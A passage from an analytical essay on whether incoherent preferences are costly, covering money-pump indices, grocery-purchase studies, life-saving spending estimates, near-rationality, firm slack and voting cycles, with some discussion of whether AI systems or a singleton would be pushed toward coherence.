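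Neither result settles the matter. Blume and Easley object that high expected returns don't ensure survival, and that the second model takes prices as given. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational traders might profit from those mistakes. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) adds that even noise traders with very little wealth can move prices, which may make it harder for them to recover from losses.

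In one example, a stock pays a dividend between 0 and 1 and is worth 0.5 when everyone is rational. A mistaken trader with almost no wealth buys claims that pay mainly when the dividend is low. In those states the other traders are so short of income that even a tiny purchase sharply raises the price of the claims. The stock, which pays little in those states, falls to about 0.25. So a mistaken trader can lose nearly all their wealth in a market and still influence prices.

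The results also depend on the structure of the market and on traders' preferences. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, overoptimistic traders can drive up the price of an asset so far that rational traders choose to save less and spend more now. This is optimal for the rational traders, but their share of wealth shrinks. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, find that accurate forecasters win if the economy's endowments or its traders' relative risk aversion are bounded, but that this result can't be extended much further. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, considers traders whose attitude to risk is separate from their willingness to move consumption between periods. For a broad range of plausible parameter values, traders with less accurate beliefs coexist with the others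 or dominate them. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), the outcome depends on how its two types of trader affect each other and on differences in the frictions they face.

One part of this research does bear on coherence, because it compares investment rules without assuming that they come from rational preferences. In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley found that wealth flows to traders whose rule makes their share of wealth grow fastest. Such a trader may be an expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs. But other expected-utility maximizers can lose everything to traders whose rules fit no rational preferences. To see how coherent preferences could ruin a trader, suppose she values every dollar equally and can repeatedly bet any amount, at even odds, on a coin that she knows lands heads 60% of the time. She maximizes expected utility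 by staking everything on heads at every toss. After ten tosses, her expected wealth is more than six times what she started with, but there is a 99.4% chance that she has nothing.

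## Losses without an exploiter and how to measure them

Nobody exploits Omohundro's driver, who still wastes time and energy circling between three cities. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example with higher stakes, taken from a psychology experiment published in 2000. Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But spending on better equipment also saves lives, so other patients may die if Johnny gets his transplant.

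Suppose one department of the hospital spends $1 million to save one life, while another turns down a $100,000 treatment that would also save one. If ten patients need the cheaper treatment, moving the $1 million to it saves ten lives instead of one. If only one patient needs it, the hospital can still save one life and keep $900,000. Nobody has cheated the hospital, and the surgeons and suppliers may be charging ordinary prices.

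Yudkowsky generalizes this. If Robert has a fixed budget, values every life equally and doesn't care about money for its own sake, then either he takes the options below some price per life and refuses those above it, or he could save more lives with the same money. He need not have a price in mind. If he accepts everything under $500,000 a life and rejects everything over $600,000, and nothing on offer falls between the two, then any price in between describes his choices equally well.

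Large options complicate the rule a little. With $100 million to spend, Robert has to pass up a $200 million program that would save 100,000 lives, although it costs only $2,000 a life. If he is down to his last $4 million, he may have to save 8 lives with it because he can't afford to save 15 for $5 million. He wastes nothing in either case, since he couldn't have done better with the money he had.

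Robert may also value some lives more than others. He could consistently hold that one child matters as much as five people in their seventies. But if his rate of exchange changes from one decision to the next, he can lose lives the way Alice lost apples by trading them for oranges and back.

### American life-saving programs

Health and safety spending in the United States is a rough test of the argument on a larger budget. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collects published estimates for 587 ways of preventing premature death and gives the net cost of each per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

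| Type of intervention | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 | $42,000 |

In a 1996 study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated how many more lives the same money could save. They used national figures for 185 life-saving interventions and asked experts how widely each was used. According to Tengs's later summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, these interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective of them would have saved about 1,230,000 years of life, or roughly 60,000 more lives a year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before and spent $31.1 billion a year less. That is more than the $21.4 billion total because some interventions save more money than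 they cost.

Consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, the best way to spend the $21.4 billion is to fund everything that costs less than about $600,000 per year of life saved and nothing that costs more. Actual spending followed no such rule, and Tengs found no relationship between how cost-effective an intervention was and how widely it was used. For example, screening black newborns for sickle cell anemia cost $236 per year of life saved, but 20% of them went unscreened, while a rule on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants was fully implemented at $5.4 million per year of life saved. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would save 192 more years of life. At the phosphorus rule's average cost, the loss from cutting its funding by that amount would be about three days of life.

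### Problems with the estimate

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objects that some of the money in this calculation was never spent. The 1996 study covered 90 toxin controls under the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had implemented only 11 of them. Yet Tengs told a Senate committee that she and Graham had assumed zero use for only 20 of the 185 interventions. They must therefore have counted spending by firms on at least 59 rules that the EPA never put into force, and moving that nonexistent money elsewhere could not save lives.

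Tengs explained that, according to the experts, firms might have adopted some of the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling thinks this unlikely, because a firm that pays to reduce pollution gets few of the benefits. She asked Tengs and Graham what rates of use they had assumed for the 79 unimplemented controls. They had still not given her the figures when she wrote *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (Heinzerling 2002). Without those figures, nobody else can work out how many of the 60,000 lives depend on spending that never happened.

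Heinzerling also found that some measures appeared more than once, with different estimates. The 1995 list gives two costs for controlling arsenic at glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, and the 1996 study includes controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants five times. So part of the spread in prices comes from analysts disagreeing about the cost of the same measure.

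Her other objections are about values. Tengs and Graham counted only years of human life, although pollution controls also prevent nonfatal illnesses and protect ecosystems. They also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life gained 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. This shrinks the benefit of preventing cancers that take decades to develop. Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, stands by the finding that reallocation would save more lives for the same money. According to Heinzerling, Tengs also argued that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, so it isn't clear that the method is biased against environmental ones.

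Heinzerling was most concerned about how people had used the estimate. Graham, who by 2002 headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, had told Congress that the existing pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder". He and others presented the 60,000 lives as evidence against federal regulation. But more than half of the potential gain was in medicine, and less than 2% could have come from moving money within the EPA.

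These objections make the figure of 60,000 unreliable, but the case for moving money to sickle cell screening is harder to dismiss. Even if the cost estimate for the phosphorus rule were a hundred times too high, screening would still save more than 200 times as many years of life per dollar.

### Whose preferences conflict?

A spread of prices is evidence of incoherent preferences only if a single agent is responsible for it and wants the same thing from every program. Doctors, parents, Congress and federal agencies all influence what Americans spend on staying alive. Each could apply a consistent price per life, but if their prices differ, their combined spending won't reflect a single price. Moving money between programs could then save more lives even though nobody's own preferences conflict.

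The EPA comes closer to being a single agent. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* concludes that the agency acted as if both costs and benefits influenced its standards. But the value it implicitly placed on preventing a case of cancer ranged from less than $100,000 for consumers who eat pesticide residues on food to $52 million for workers who apply the pesticides. The agency's preferences may still be coherent. It may have wanted to protect workers more because they are exposed to more pollution, much as Robert may favor children. To show a conflict, one would have to find another case where the agency favored consumers over workers without a reason it would accept.

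The law also contributed to the differences in how much the EPA paid to save a life. After a 1987 lawsuit, the agency could consider costs in setting certain air pollution standards only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Other statutes required it to balance costs against benefits from the start. An agency that obeys both kinds of law will pay more to save a life under one than under the other, even if its staff are consistent.

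Ignorance can also make an agent inefficient. One option on Robert's list is to spend $10,000 training nurses in hygiene, which would save an expected 100 lives. A hospital that turns this down may not know how well the training works, in which case it is inefficient but not incoherent.

The American figures therefore only partly support premise 2, that incoherent agents actually lose by being incoherent. They suggest that a spender can waste a great deal without being exploited, but they don't show how much of the waste comes from conflicting preferences. They also make premise 3 look more doubtful, because the losses hardly affect the organizations that cause them. A hospital that spends too much to save one life and too little to save another still balances its books, and the loss falls on patients who might have lived.

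### Measuring incoherence in money

To separate incoherence from other kinds of waste, economists can look at what one buyer chooses at different prices. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give an example with two goods, which could be bread and milk. In week 1, a loaf costs $1 and a bottle of milk $2. In week 2, the prices are the other way round. The shopper buys more of whichever is expensive:

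| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 loaf, 2 bottles | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| 2 loaves, 1 bottle | $4 | $5 (bought) |

In week 1, she could have bought the bread-heavy basket for a dollar less, so her choice suggests that she prefers the milk-heavy one. In week 2, her choice suggests the opposite. If she had bought each basket in the other week, she would have had the same food over the two weeks for $8 instead of $10. An arbitrageur could make $2 by buying each basket when it is cheap and selling it to her when it is expensive. Even without an arbitrageur, she spent $2 more than she needed to.

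She breaks a rule that economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A purchase reveals that the buyer likes her basket at least as much as any other she could have afforded, and strictly more than any that would have cost less. The axiom forbids cycles of these revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. Sidney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them all.

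That test gives only a yes or a no, and a household that wastes a cent fails it just as surely as one that wastes half its income. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, therefore proposed a money pump index. For a cycle of *n* purchases, it is

$$MPI = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k \cdot (x^k - x^{k+1})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k \cdot x^k}$$

where $x^k$ is the basket bought at prices $p^k$, the dot product gives what a basket costs at those prices, and $x^{n+1}$ is the first basket again. The top line is what an arbitrageur could extract, and the bottom line is what the buyer spent. For the bread and milk, the index is

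$$\frac{(5-4)+(5-4)}{5+5} = 0.2$$

or 20% of her spending.

Afriat had already suggested another measure, his efficiency index, which depends on how much waste we must allow for to remove the contradiction. Suppose a $5 purchase reveals a strict preference only over baskets costing less than $4, because the shopper may waste the last dollar. Neither of her purchases then reveals a strict preference over the other basket, so the contradiction disappears. Afriat's index is 4/5, or 0.8, which also amounts to 20% waste.

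The two measures give different results if her mistakes differ in size. Suppose the week 2 prices were $1.70 for bread and $1.60 for milk. The bread-heavy basket would still cost $5, but the milk-heavy one would cost $4.90, so she would waste $1 in week 1 and only 10 cents in week 2. The money pump index counts both mistakes, which total $1.10 of the $10 she spends, or 11%. Afriat's index implies only 2% waste, because excusing the 10-cent mistake is enough to break the cycle. Echenique and colleagues construct an extreme case with three purchases, in which Afriat's index shows no waste while the money pump index can be made arbitrarily close to 100%.

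Lanier and colleagues prove that if the shopper has the same well-behaved utility function every week and cares about her total utility over all the weeks, then the most an arbitrageur could extract by reshuffling her baskets equals the least she could have wasted. That minimum assumes the utility function most favorable to her, so she may have wasted more if her real tastes are different.

### Two years of groceries

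Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern American city, using supermarket records from June 1991 to June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods to reduce the effect of stockpiling. Of these households, 396 violated the axiom at least once, but the violations were mostly small. The average index was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month for a household spending the average of $213. Few households had a typical index above 10%. Poorer households tended to have higher ones.

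Premise 3 depends on the loss share, which is the loss from incoherence in a period divided by the agent's total resources. For these households, the loss share was probably well below 6%, because the index covers only the periods involved in a violation. The median household had two violating pairs of periods out of a possible 325. If those pairs cover four separate periods, the household wasted about $51 of the roughly $5,500 it spent on food over the two years, which is just under 1% of its food budget and a smaller share of its income.

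Even this may overstate the loss, since the violations could come from errors in the data. The records show shelf prices, but households paid a different price in 14% of purchases, mainly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues calculated how large an index such errors could produce in a perfectly consistent household, and found that errors could explain every observed violation. When they assumed errors a fifth as large, about 5% of the violations were too large to explain this way. The data are therefore compatible with consistent households, but the test is lenient by design, so the households may still have been inconsistent.

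Passing the test is weak evidence of coherence too. Echenique and colleagues also simulated shoppers who divided each household's budget among the goods at random, and on average only 3 or 4 out of 494 violated the axiom. A household with no stable preferences could therefore pass. A buyer can violate the axiom only if prices change enough to make her choose between the same baskets at different relative prices. If her income changes much more than prices do, she can afford everything in one period that she could afford in another, and more. If she also spends her whole budget each time, her choices can't violate the axiom.

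A pump can also appear when choices are coherent. Lanier and colleagues imagine someone who buys one unit each of two goods when they cost $1 each, then two units of each in the festive season, when they cost $2 each. She could have saved $2 by buying the larger basket earlier and the smaller one during the season, but she wanted more of both goods for the festivities. Her purchases satisfy the axiom because she couldn't have afforded the larger basket on what she spent earlier. Changing tastes can also cause real violations, so Echenique and colleagues checked whether seasonal demand for ice cream explained any of theirs. It didn't seem to, since the average index was lower between summer and winter (1.52%) than between winter and spring (2.16%).

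Both indices leave out mistakes that don't involve a contradiction. Someone who always buys a cheap printer without checking the price of ink may score zero on the money pump index while wasting thousands of dollars. Grocery purchases also reveal little about attitudes to risk. A household could buy bread and milk with perfect consistency and still have the Allais preferences, which would cost it money only when it had to choose between gambles.

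## Whether the cost shrinks or grows with resources and reach

The median household in the grocery study wasted at most about 1% of its food budget through inconsistent choices. A household a thousand times richer might waste the same percentage, or far less, or more. It depends on how its losses grow as its wealth does. An agent's loss share for a year is

$$\text{loss share} = \frac{n \times \ell}{W}$$

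where *n* is the number of times that year its incoherence costs it something, *ℓ* is the average loss each time, and *W* is its total resources. Getting richer reduces the loss share only if *W* grows faster than *n* × *ℓ*.

### Three ways losses could grow

If the fruit agent completes its three-cent cycle 1,000 times a day, it loses $10,950 a year. That is 1.1% of $1 million but only 0.0011% of $1 billion, which would earn that much interest within hours. This assumes the agent keeps paying a cent to swap single pieces of fruit however rich it becomes.

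But richer agents usually make bigger deals, so their losses can grow with their wealth. Laibson's naive consumer lost almost 6% of her food to a lone arbitrageur, and she would have lost the same percentage had she started with a million times as much, because her preferences depend only on proportions. An agent that loses 1% of its wealth this way every year will have about 37% as much after a century as an otherwise identical rival. It can still become rich in that time. If both start with $1 million, earn 5% a year and reinvest everything, the rival ends up with about $131 million and the agent with the yearly loss has about $48 million.

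Losses could also grow faster than wealth. If an agent had ten times as many costly episodes each time it became ten times richer, and lost twice as much in each, the share of its wealth lost each year would double. An agent that lost 1.1% a year as a millionaire would lose 8.8% a year as a billionaire. With a 5% return, it would stop growing at about $155 million, where its losses would cancel out its earnings.

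| How losses grow | Yearly loss with $1 million | Yearly loss with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $10,950 (1.1%) | $10,950 (0.0011%) |
| In proportion to wealth | $10,000 (1%) | $10 million (1%) |
| Twentyfold for each tenfold rise in wealth | $10,950 (1.1%) | $87.6 million (8.8%) |

The last row should be taken seriously partly because opportunities for conflict multiply quickly as an agent's reach grows. An agent that deals in 10 goods has 120 sets of three among which its preferences could be circular, and one that deals in 100 goods has 161,700. These counts are upper limits, since most of the sets may be consistent and the goods in most of the others may never come up together.

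Greater intelligence might make an agent's preferences less coherent. Bales points out that an agent with a more detailed picture of the world can have more detailed preferences. This gives it more ways to violate the axioms and makes the violations harder to spot. He also mentions the observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. He doesn't regard either point as decisive, and a more intelligent agent should also be better at finding its own mistakes.

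### Whether wealth attracts exploiters

A rich agent is also a more attractive target. Firms face this problem with patent trolls, companies that collect patents to demand fees or sue instead of making products. Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019), in *Patent Trolls*, studied lawsuits against publicly traded American companies from 2005 to 2015. Trolls were roughly twice as likely to sue a company when its cash was one standard deviation higher. Cash in parts of the business unrelated to the patent predicted lawsuits almost as well as cash in the relevant part.

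Other plaintiffs didn't behave this way. Companies that make products, such as IBM and Intel, were if anything slightly less likely to sue cash-rich firms over patents, and cash didn't predict lawsuits over contracts, labor or the environment either. So wealth seems to attract exploiters who look for money wherever they can find it. Wealth can also buy some protection, since trolls were more likely to sue companies with small legal teams.

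The trolls' victims don't need to have incoherent preferences. A company may settle a weak lawsuit because fighting it would cost more. Cohen and colleagues also don't show that the total cost of suits grows faster than a company's cash, which would have to happen for the share of wealth lost to rise with wealth. Their results make accelerating losses plausible for an agent with a known preference cycle, but they aren't evidence that such losses occur.

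### Small mistakes near the best choice

There is also a reason to expect some losses to be tiny even for an agent of modest means. In 1985, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that an agent that departs slightly from its best choice loses very little, although the departure can matter a good deal to everyone else. They called such behavior near-rational. Let *V(x)* be what the agent gets from choosing *x*, and let *x\** be its best choice. If *V* is smooth and *x\** isn't at the edge of what is possible, then a small error *ε* costs about

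$$V(x^*) - V(x^* + \varepsilon) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,V''(x^*)\,\varepsilon^2$$

The formula has no term in *ε* alone because the slope is zero at the best choice, just as the ground is level at the top of a hill. Economists call the loss second-order because it depends on the square of the error, so an error a tenth as large causes a hundredth of the loss.

Suppose a museum has the same costs however many people come, and gets 100 − 10*p* visitors a day when a ticket costs *p* dollars. Its best price is $5, which brings in 50 visitors and $250. If it charges $5.50 by mistake, it gets 45 visitors and $247.50, so a 10% error in the price loses it 1% of its revenue. At $5, the visits are worth $125 more to the visitors in total than they pay, but at $5.50 this falls to $101.25, a drop of 19%. The visitors lose a larger share because $5 was already more than the best price for them, so even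 a small increase hurts them.

Households in Alaska seem to make mistakes of this kind. Every October, the state pays its residents an equal share of the income from its oil fund. They know the amount in advance, so on the standard economic model they should spread the money over the year. Many spend it when it arrives. Kueng (2015), in *Explaining Consumption Excess Sensitivity with Near-Rationality*, estimates the cost of spending it all at once, as a fraction of the household's resources, at about

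$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(T-1)\left(\frac{D}{C}\right)^2$$

where *D* is the household's dividend, *C* is its total spending over *T* periods, and *γ* measures how much it dislikes uneven spending. With *γ* = 1 and four quarters, a family that receives $4,000 and normally spends $40,000 a year loses the equivalent of 1.5% of its spending, or $600. A family that receives the same amount and spends $200,000 loses 0.06%, or $120. Here the richer family loses less even in dollars.

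People appear to respond to this difference. When Kueng sorted households by how much they stood to lose, those with the least at stake spent about 80% of the dividend soon after it arrived, and those with the most at stake spent about 15%. Poor households with little savings also spent heavily, probably because they couldn't borrow to smooth their spending. In the published version, *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (2018), Kueng finds that high-income households with plenty of available money spent more than half of the dividend within a quarter, but their losses came to less than 0.1% of wealth. Their carelessness about timing doesn't require conflicting preferences, but the results do show people tolerating a mistake year after year when it costs them little. If many households make the same mistake at once, the effect on the economy can still be large, and the same would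 be true of many copies of one AI model.

Some incoherence is near-rational in Akerlof and Yellen's sense. If one hospital department will pay up to $500,000 to save a life and another up to $550,000, the hospital misdirects money only on treatments that cost between those two amounts per life saved, and each misdirected dollar loses less than a tenth of its benefit. Halving the gap roughly halves both the misdirected money and the loss per dollar, so the total loss falls to about a quarter.

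The fruit cycle is different because the agent prefers some other fruit to whichever one it holds, so it has no best choice to be close to. Each round costs three cents, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the agent's preferences were weaker, it might pay only a tenth of a cent per swap, but the losses would still add up for as long as someone kept making the offers. Akerlof and Yellen's result doesn't limit how long that could be.

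### Are consistent people richer?

The loss-share model includes only the direct losses from incoherence. An agent that is inconsistent in small matters might also manage its larger affairs badly, and then the cost could be much higher than a few cents a round. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in how consistently people chose in an experiment was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth.

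In the experiment, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices online. In each choice, they divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed every round. Giving up a point in one account might add two to the other. The computer would pay out only one of the accounts, with equal chances, at 25 euro cents a point. The researchers scored each person with Afriat's efficiency index. The average was 0.881, or about 12% waste. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people.

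In an earlier version of the paper, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) base their main estimate on 517 households, comparing each household's wealth with the consistency score of whoever handled its finances. Among households with similar incomes, education and occupations, a score one standard deviation higher went with 18% more wealth. Including households where someone under 35 handled the finances reduced this to 15%.

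Consistency may have made these people richer, but something else could have caused both. The researchers accounted for several other factors, including past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live, and none changed the estimate much. Intelligence might explain part of the link. Each additional correct answer on a three-question reasoning test was associated with about 12% more wealth, and accounting for test scores somewhat weakened the link between consistency and wealth.

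Causation could also run from wealth to consistency. Someone who has managed a large portfolio for decades has had practice at this kind of choice, and someone with no money worries may find it easier to concentrate. Controlling for other characteristics doesn't rule this out, because the study measured each person's consistency only once. To find out, researchers would need to test people before and after their wealth changed for an unrelated reason, such as a lottery win.

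Even if consistency does lead to wealth, it probably doesn't do so by preventing preference cycles. People with higher consistency scores were more likely to own their homes, which has tax advantages in the Netherlands, and kept slightly less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts, so they may have chosen better investments. The score also misses some expensive mistakes. A person who put every point into the same account each time would get a perfect score, even though in many rounds that account was the more expensive of two equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues calculated a stricter score that penalizes this, but adding it to the original score did not improve their predictions of wealth.

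A perfect score also doesn't make someone an expected-utility maximizer, because the test covers completeness and transitivity but not independence. So the Dutch results modestly support premise 3. Inconsistent households tend to have less, but the difference may come mostly from ordinary bad decisions, and the households persist despite it. The percentages also can't help us choose between fixed and proportional losses, because the researchers assumed a proportional effect in their main statistical model.

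### The price of a repair

An agent that loses only a small share of its wealth to incoherent preferences can survive the loss, so fixing them is less urgent, but it can still be worthwhile. At an interest rate of 5%, ending a permanent loss of $10,950 a year is worth $219,000 to a millionaire or a billionaire, so both should pay for a repair that costs $100. If the agent instead loses 1% of its wealth every year, the repair is worth up to a fifth of everything it has, which is $200,000 for the millionaire and $200 million for the billionaire.

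However, Bales gives three reasons to think that making an AI system fully immune to money pumps would take more effort than it is worth. One is that developers could use the same effort to improve the system in other ways, such as teaching it finance, which might save it more money than coherent preferences would. Bales allows that this trade-off could disappear if developers had enough resources to do everything, which is one way that abundance might lead to more coherence.

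Maximizing expected utility exactly also takes a lot of computation, because an agent has to take account of every state the world might be in. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion possible states, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. No feasible increase in wealth keeps up with that. An agent can ignore most of the facts, but then it may miss something important. It can also settle for an approximation. Bales thinks considerations of exploitability show, at most, that AI systems will be pushed towards approximately maximizing expected utility. He expects the pressure to be strongest in situations that the system often meets and in those where someone is likely to exploit it.

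His last example involves an AI system that designs its own successor. Suppose the designer has the fruit agent's circular preferences. A successor with a transitive ranking must lack at least one of these preferences. If it prefers apples to quinces, it will pay a cent to swap a quince for an apple, and the designer, which prefers quinces, will see this as paying to make things worse. (This assumes the designer cares about more than which fruit it holds itself.) But the successor will stop once it has the apple, while a copy of the designer could go on paying forever. Whether the designer would rather have this successor or a copy of itself depends on whether it compares single swaps or whole histories.

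Grace raises a more basic doubt about whether an incoherent agent has any reason of its own to become more coherent. An agent might be indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It has no objection to buying an apple for $2 and selling it for $1, so its preferences imply that losing a dollar makes no difference. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to it, the loaf is worth one apple and also two apples. By connecting enough trades like these, the agent could conclude that almost anything is as good as anything else. Grace compares this to logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. The agent could therefore justify making its preferences less coherent as easily as making them more coherent.

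Grace also observed that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that they tend to become more coherent over time. This may be because they don't give every chain of trades equal weight. If the fruit agent had to choose between a quince and the same quince with three cents less, it would keep the three cents. If it gives that direct comparison more weight than the swaps that led to the loss, it has a reason to change. An agent that only considers the next swap has no such reason, although its makers might have a reason to change it.

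### An agent without rivals

For an agent with competitors, even small, steady losses may eventually matter. In a 2009 essay called *This Is the Dream Time*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people in rich countries live in an unusual period when such losses matter less, because wealth cushions their mistakes. They can lead long and happy lives while acting on wildly false beliefs and on values that do nothing for their survival. Our ancestors lived close to subsistence and had less room for this, and Hanson expects the same will be true of our distant descendants. He noted that rich nations are having fewer children, but some groups within them, such as the Hutterites, a religious community with large families, are growing much faster.

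Hanson was writing about delusions and unhelpful values, which can be coherent. For example, someone can want to write poetry and have no children without contradicting themselves. Spare resources would also protect an agent with conflicting preferences, but on Hanson's account they last only until faster-growing competitors use them up.

It could last much longer if no such competitors can arise. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government or a superintelligent machine could be one. Bostrom says the damage is normally limited when a state adopts a ruinous economic system, because other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and better technology may reach it from abroad. None of these would help under a bad singleton, which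 might also be permanently stable.

A singleton could be incoherent even if everyone in it is coherent. Bostrom says it might contain a great variety of independent agents and let them choose its goals, in which case it could have the same voting cycles as a company board. No outsider could profit from those cycles, but people inside it might, and a singleton that kept reversing its plans would waste resources even if nobody exploited it.

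Such a singleton would survive but give up a great deal that it wants. Suppose it controls an economy that produces $100 trillion a year and wants to save lives, which it can do for $500,000 each. A leak of 0.0011% would cost it $1.1 billion a year, enough to save about 2,200 lives. A leak of 1% would cost it $1 trillion a year, enough to save 2 million. If the singleton values each life equally, however many it has already saved, its losses matter more as it grows, even when they are a shrinking share of its output. Premise 3 can therefore be true of an agent whose survival was never in doubt. It is less likely to be true of an agent that cares about proportions, like the naive consumer, who finds 0.0011% trivial whether she is rich or poor.

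The singleton would still have to discover the avoidable loss. Bostrom points out that flourishing neighbors can inspire a badly run state to reform. A singleton has no neighbors to compare itself with, so it could go on losing 2,200 lives a year with no sign that it could have saved them.

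## How organizational slack pays for conflicting demands

Companies, unlike a singleton, have competitors and can learn from other companies, yet many keep pursuing conflicting aims. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March argued that a company can put off settling its conflicts while it has resources to spare. Their explanation bears on premise 4, the claim that something corrects or replaces agents that lose by being incoherent.

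### The firm as a coalition

Cyert and March treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who each want something different from it, whereas economists had usually treated it as a single agent that maximizes profit. In *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, Gibbons (2019) quotes their remark that people have goals but "collectivities of people do not".

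If everyone in the coalition wanted only money, they could agree on how to divide the profits and then maximize them. But Cyert and March observed that many of the inducements holding a coalition together are promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. A dean can pay two groups in cash without contradiction, but can't promise each priority over the other. A manager who makes enough such promises will probably commit the organization to conflicting policies.

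Members stay only if they get enough out of the arrangement. If *R* is everything the firm has to distribute and *mᵢ* is the least that member *i* will accept, its slack is

$$S = R - \sum_i m_i$$

In the standard model of a competitive market, slack falls to zero once the market reaches equilibrium. Cyert and March thought that real firms usually have some slack, often hidden in higher wages, higher dividends or lower prices than the firm needs to offer.

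*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* calls the way firms live with their conflicts "quasi-resolution". A firm gives each problem to a department, which solves it without considering how the solution affects the others. Departments aim for acceptable results rather than the best possible ones, so several can succeed at once even if their aims aren't fully consistent. When demands do conflict, managers attend to them one at a time, so nobody has to weigh one against another.

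Firms use slack to cover the costs of the resulting inconsistencies. Slack also affects whether people look for something better, because they mostly start searching when results fall short of a target. *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (Augier, 2009) describes how changes in slack partly regulate this search. A firm with plenty to spare misses fewer of its targets, so its managers have fewer chances to notice the conflict, although they also have the resources to investigate problems that aren't urgent.

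### A company that changes its mind every quarter

Suppose the sales department of a chair maker wants 3,000 chairs in stock, so it never has to turn away an order. The finance department wants 1,000, because unsold chairs tie up money. In January, managers worry about lost orders, so the factory works overtime to build up the stock. In April, they worry about cash, so they sell the extra chairs at a discount. They keep switching all year, and each switch costs $30,000.

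The company takes in $1 million a quarter and has to pay out $980,000 to keep everyone it needs, which leaves $20,000 to spare. Its reversals cost another $30,000 a quarter, so it draws $10,000 a quarter from the $200,000 it has in the bank. That reserve lasts five years. With $30,000 a quarter to spare, the company could keep changing its mind forever.

This policy is dominated, because changing over once a year would give each department its way just as often and save the company $90,000 a year. Customers who buy the discounted chairs gain a little, but nobody has set out to exploit the company. An outsider could conclude that the company consistently prefers large stocks in January and July and small ones in April and October, but nobody who works there has that preference.

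Once the reserve is gone, the company can't pay for another reversal without giving somebody less than they need to stay. It may first find slack elsewhere. For example, if it has been paying shareholders $10,000 a quarter more than they require, it can cut the dividend and carry on as before. If there is nothing left to cut and no outside funder covers the loss, managers have to consider both demands together. They may settle on a fixed level of stock, which would make the company more coherent. But the head of sales might quit and take her customers with her, or the company might miss a payment to its suppliers and fail.

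The company may still be well run. Gibbons reads March as arguing that when interests conflict and contracts can't cover everything, second-best performance is the most anyone can hope for. To settle the dispute over stock, managers would need figures from the two departments, and both have reason to slant them. If settling it would cost more than the reversals do, a sensible owner might let the reversals continue.

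### Votes that go in circles

The three directors from the earlier example, Alice, Bob and Carol, could produce conflicting decisions even without separate departments or broken promises. These rankings give them a cycle:

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Bales thinks companies keep majority voting because such cycles do little harm or because the benefits of voting this way outweigh the harm. He says the same of democracies, where each government may rank policies consistently but successive elections can produce a cycle.

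This explanation relies on competition to eliminate costly procedures. But majority voting may cost a fair amount and survive because companies have enough slack to afford it. Weak competition could have the same effect. And if a company's rivals also decide by majority vote, none of them gains an advantage from its cycles. The survival of majority voting is therefore only weak evidence that cycles cost little, so it helps to look at the votes themselves.

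Cycles may be rare. If each director ranked three plans at random, 12 of the 216 (6 × 6 × 6) possible combinations of rankings would produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. With four plans, the chance that no plan beats all the others rises to 11.1%. But directors don't rank plans at random. If the plans are a small, a medium and a large budget, and each director prefers budgets closer to their own ideal, there can't be a cycle. The middle director's favorite beats any larger budget because the director who wants to spend less also votes for it, and it beats any smaller budget because the director who wants to spend more does. Cycles are more likely when directors are dividing money among their own projects, since any two can agree to take the third one's share.

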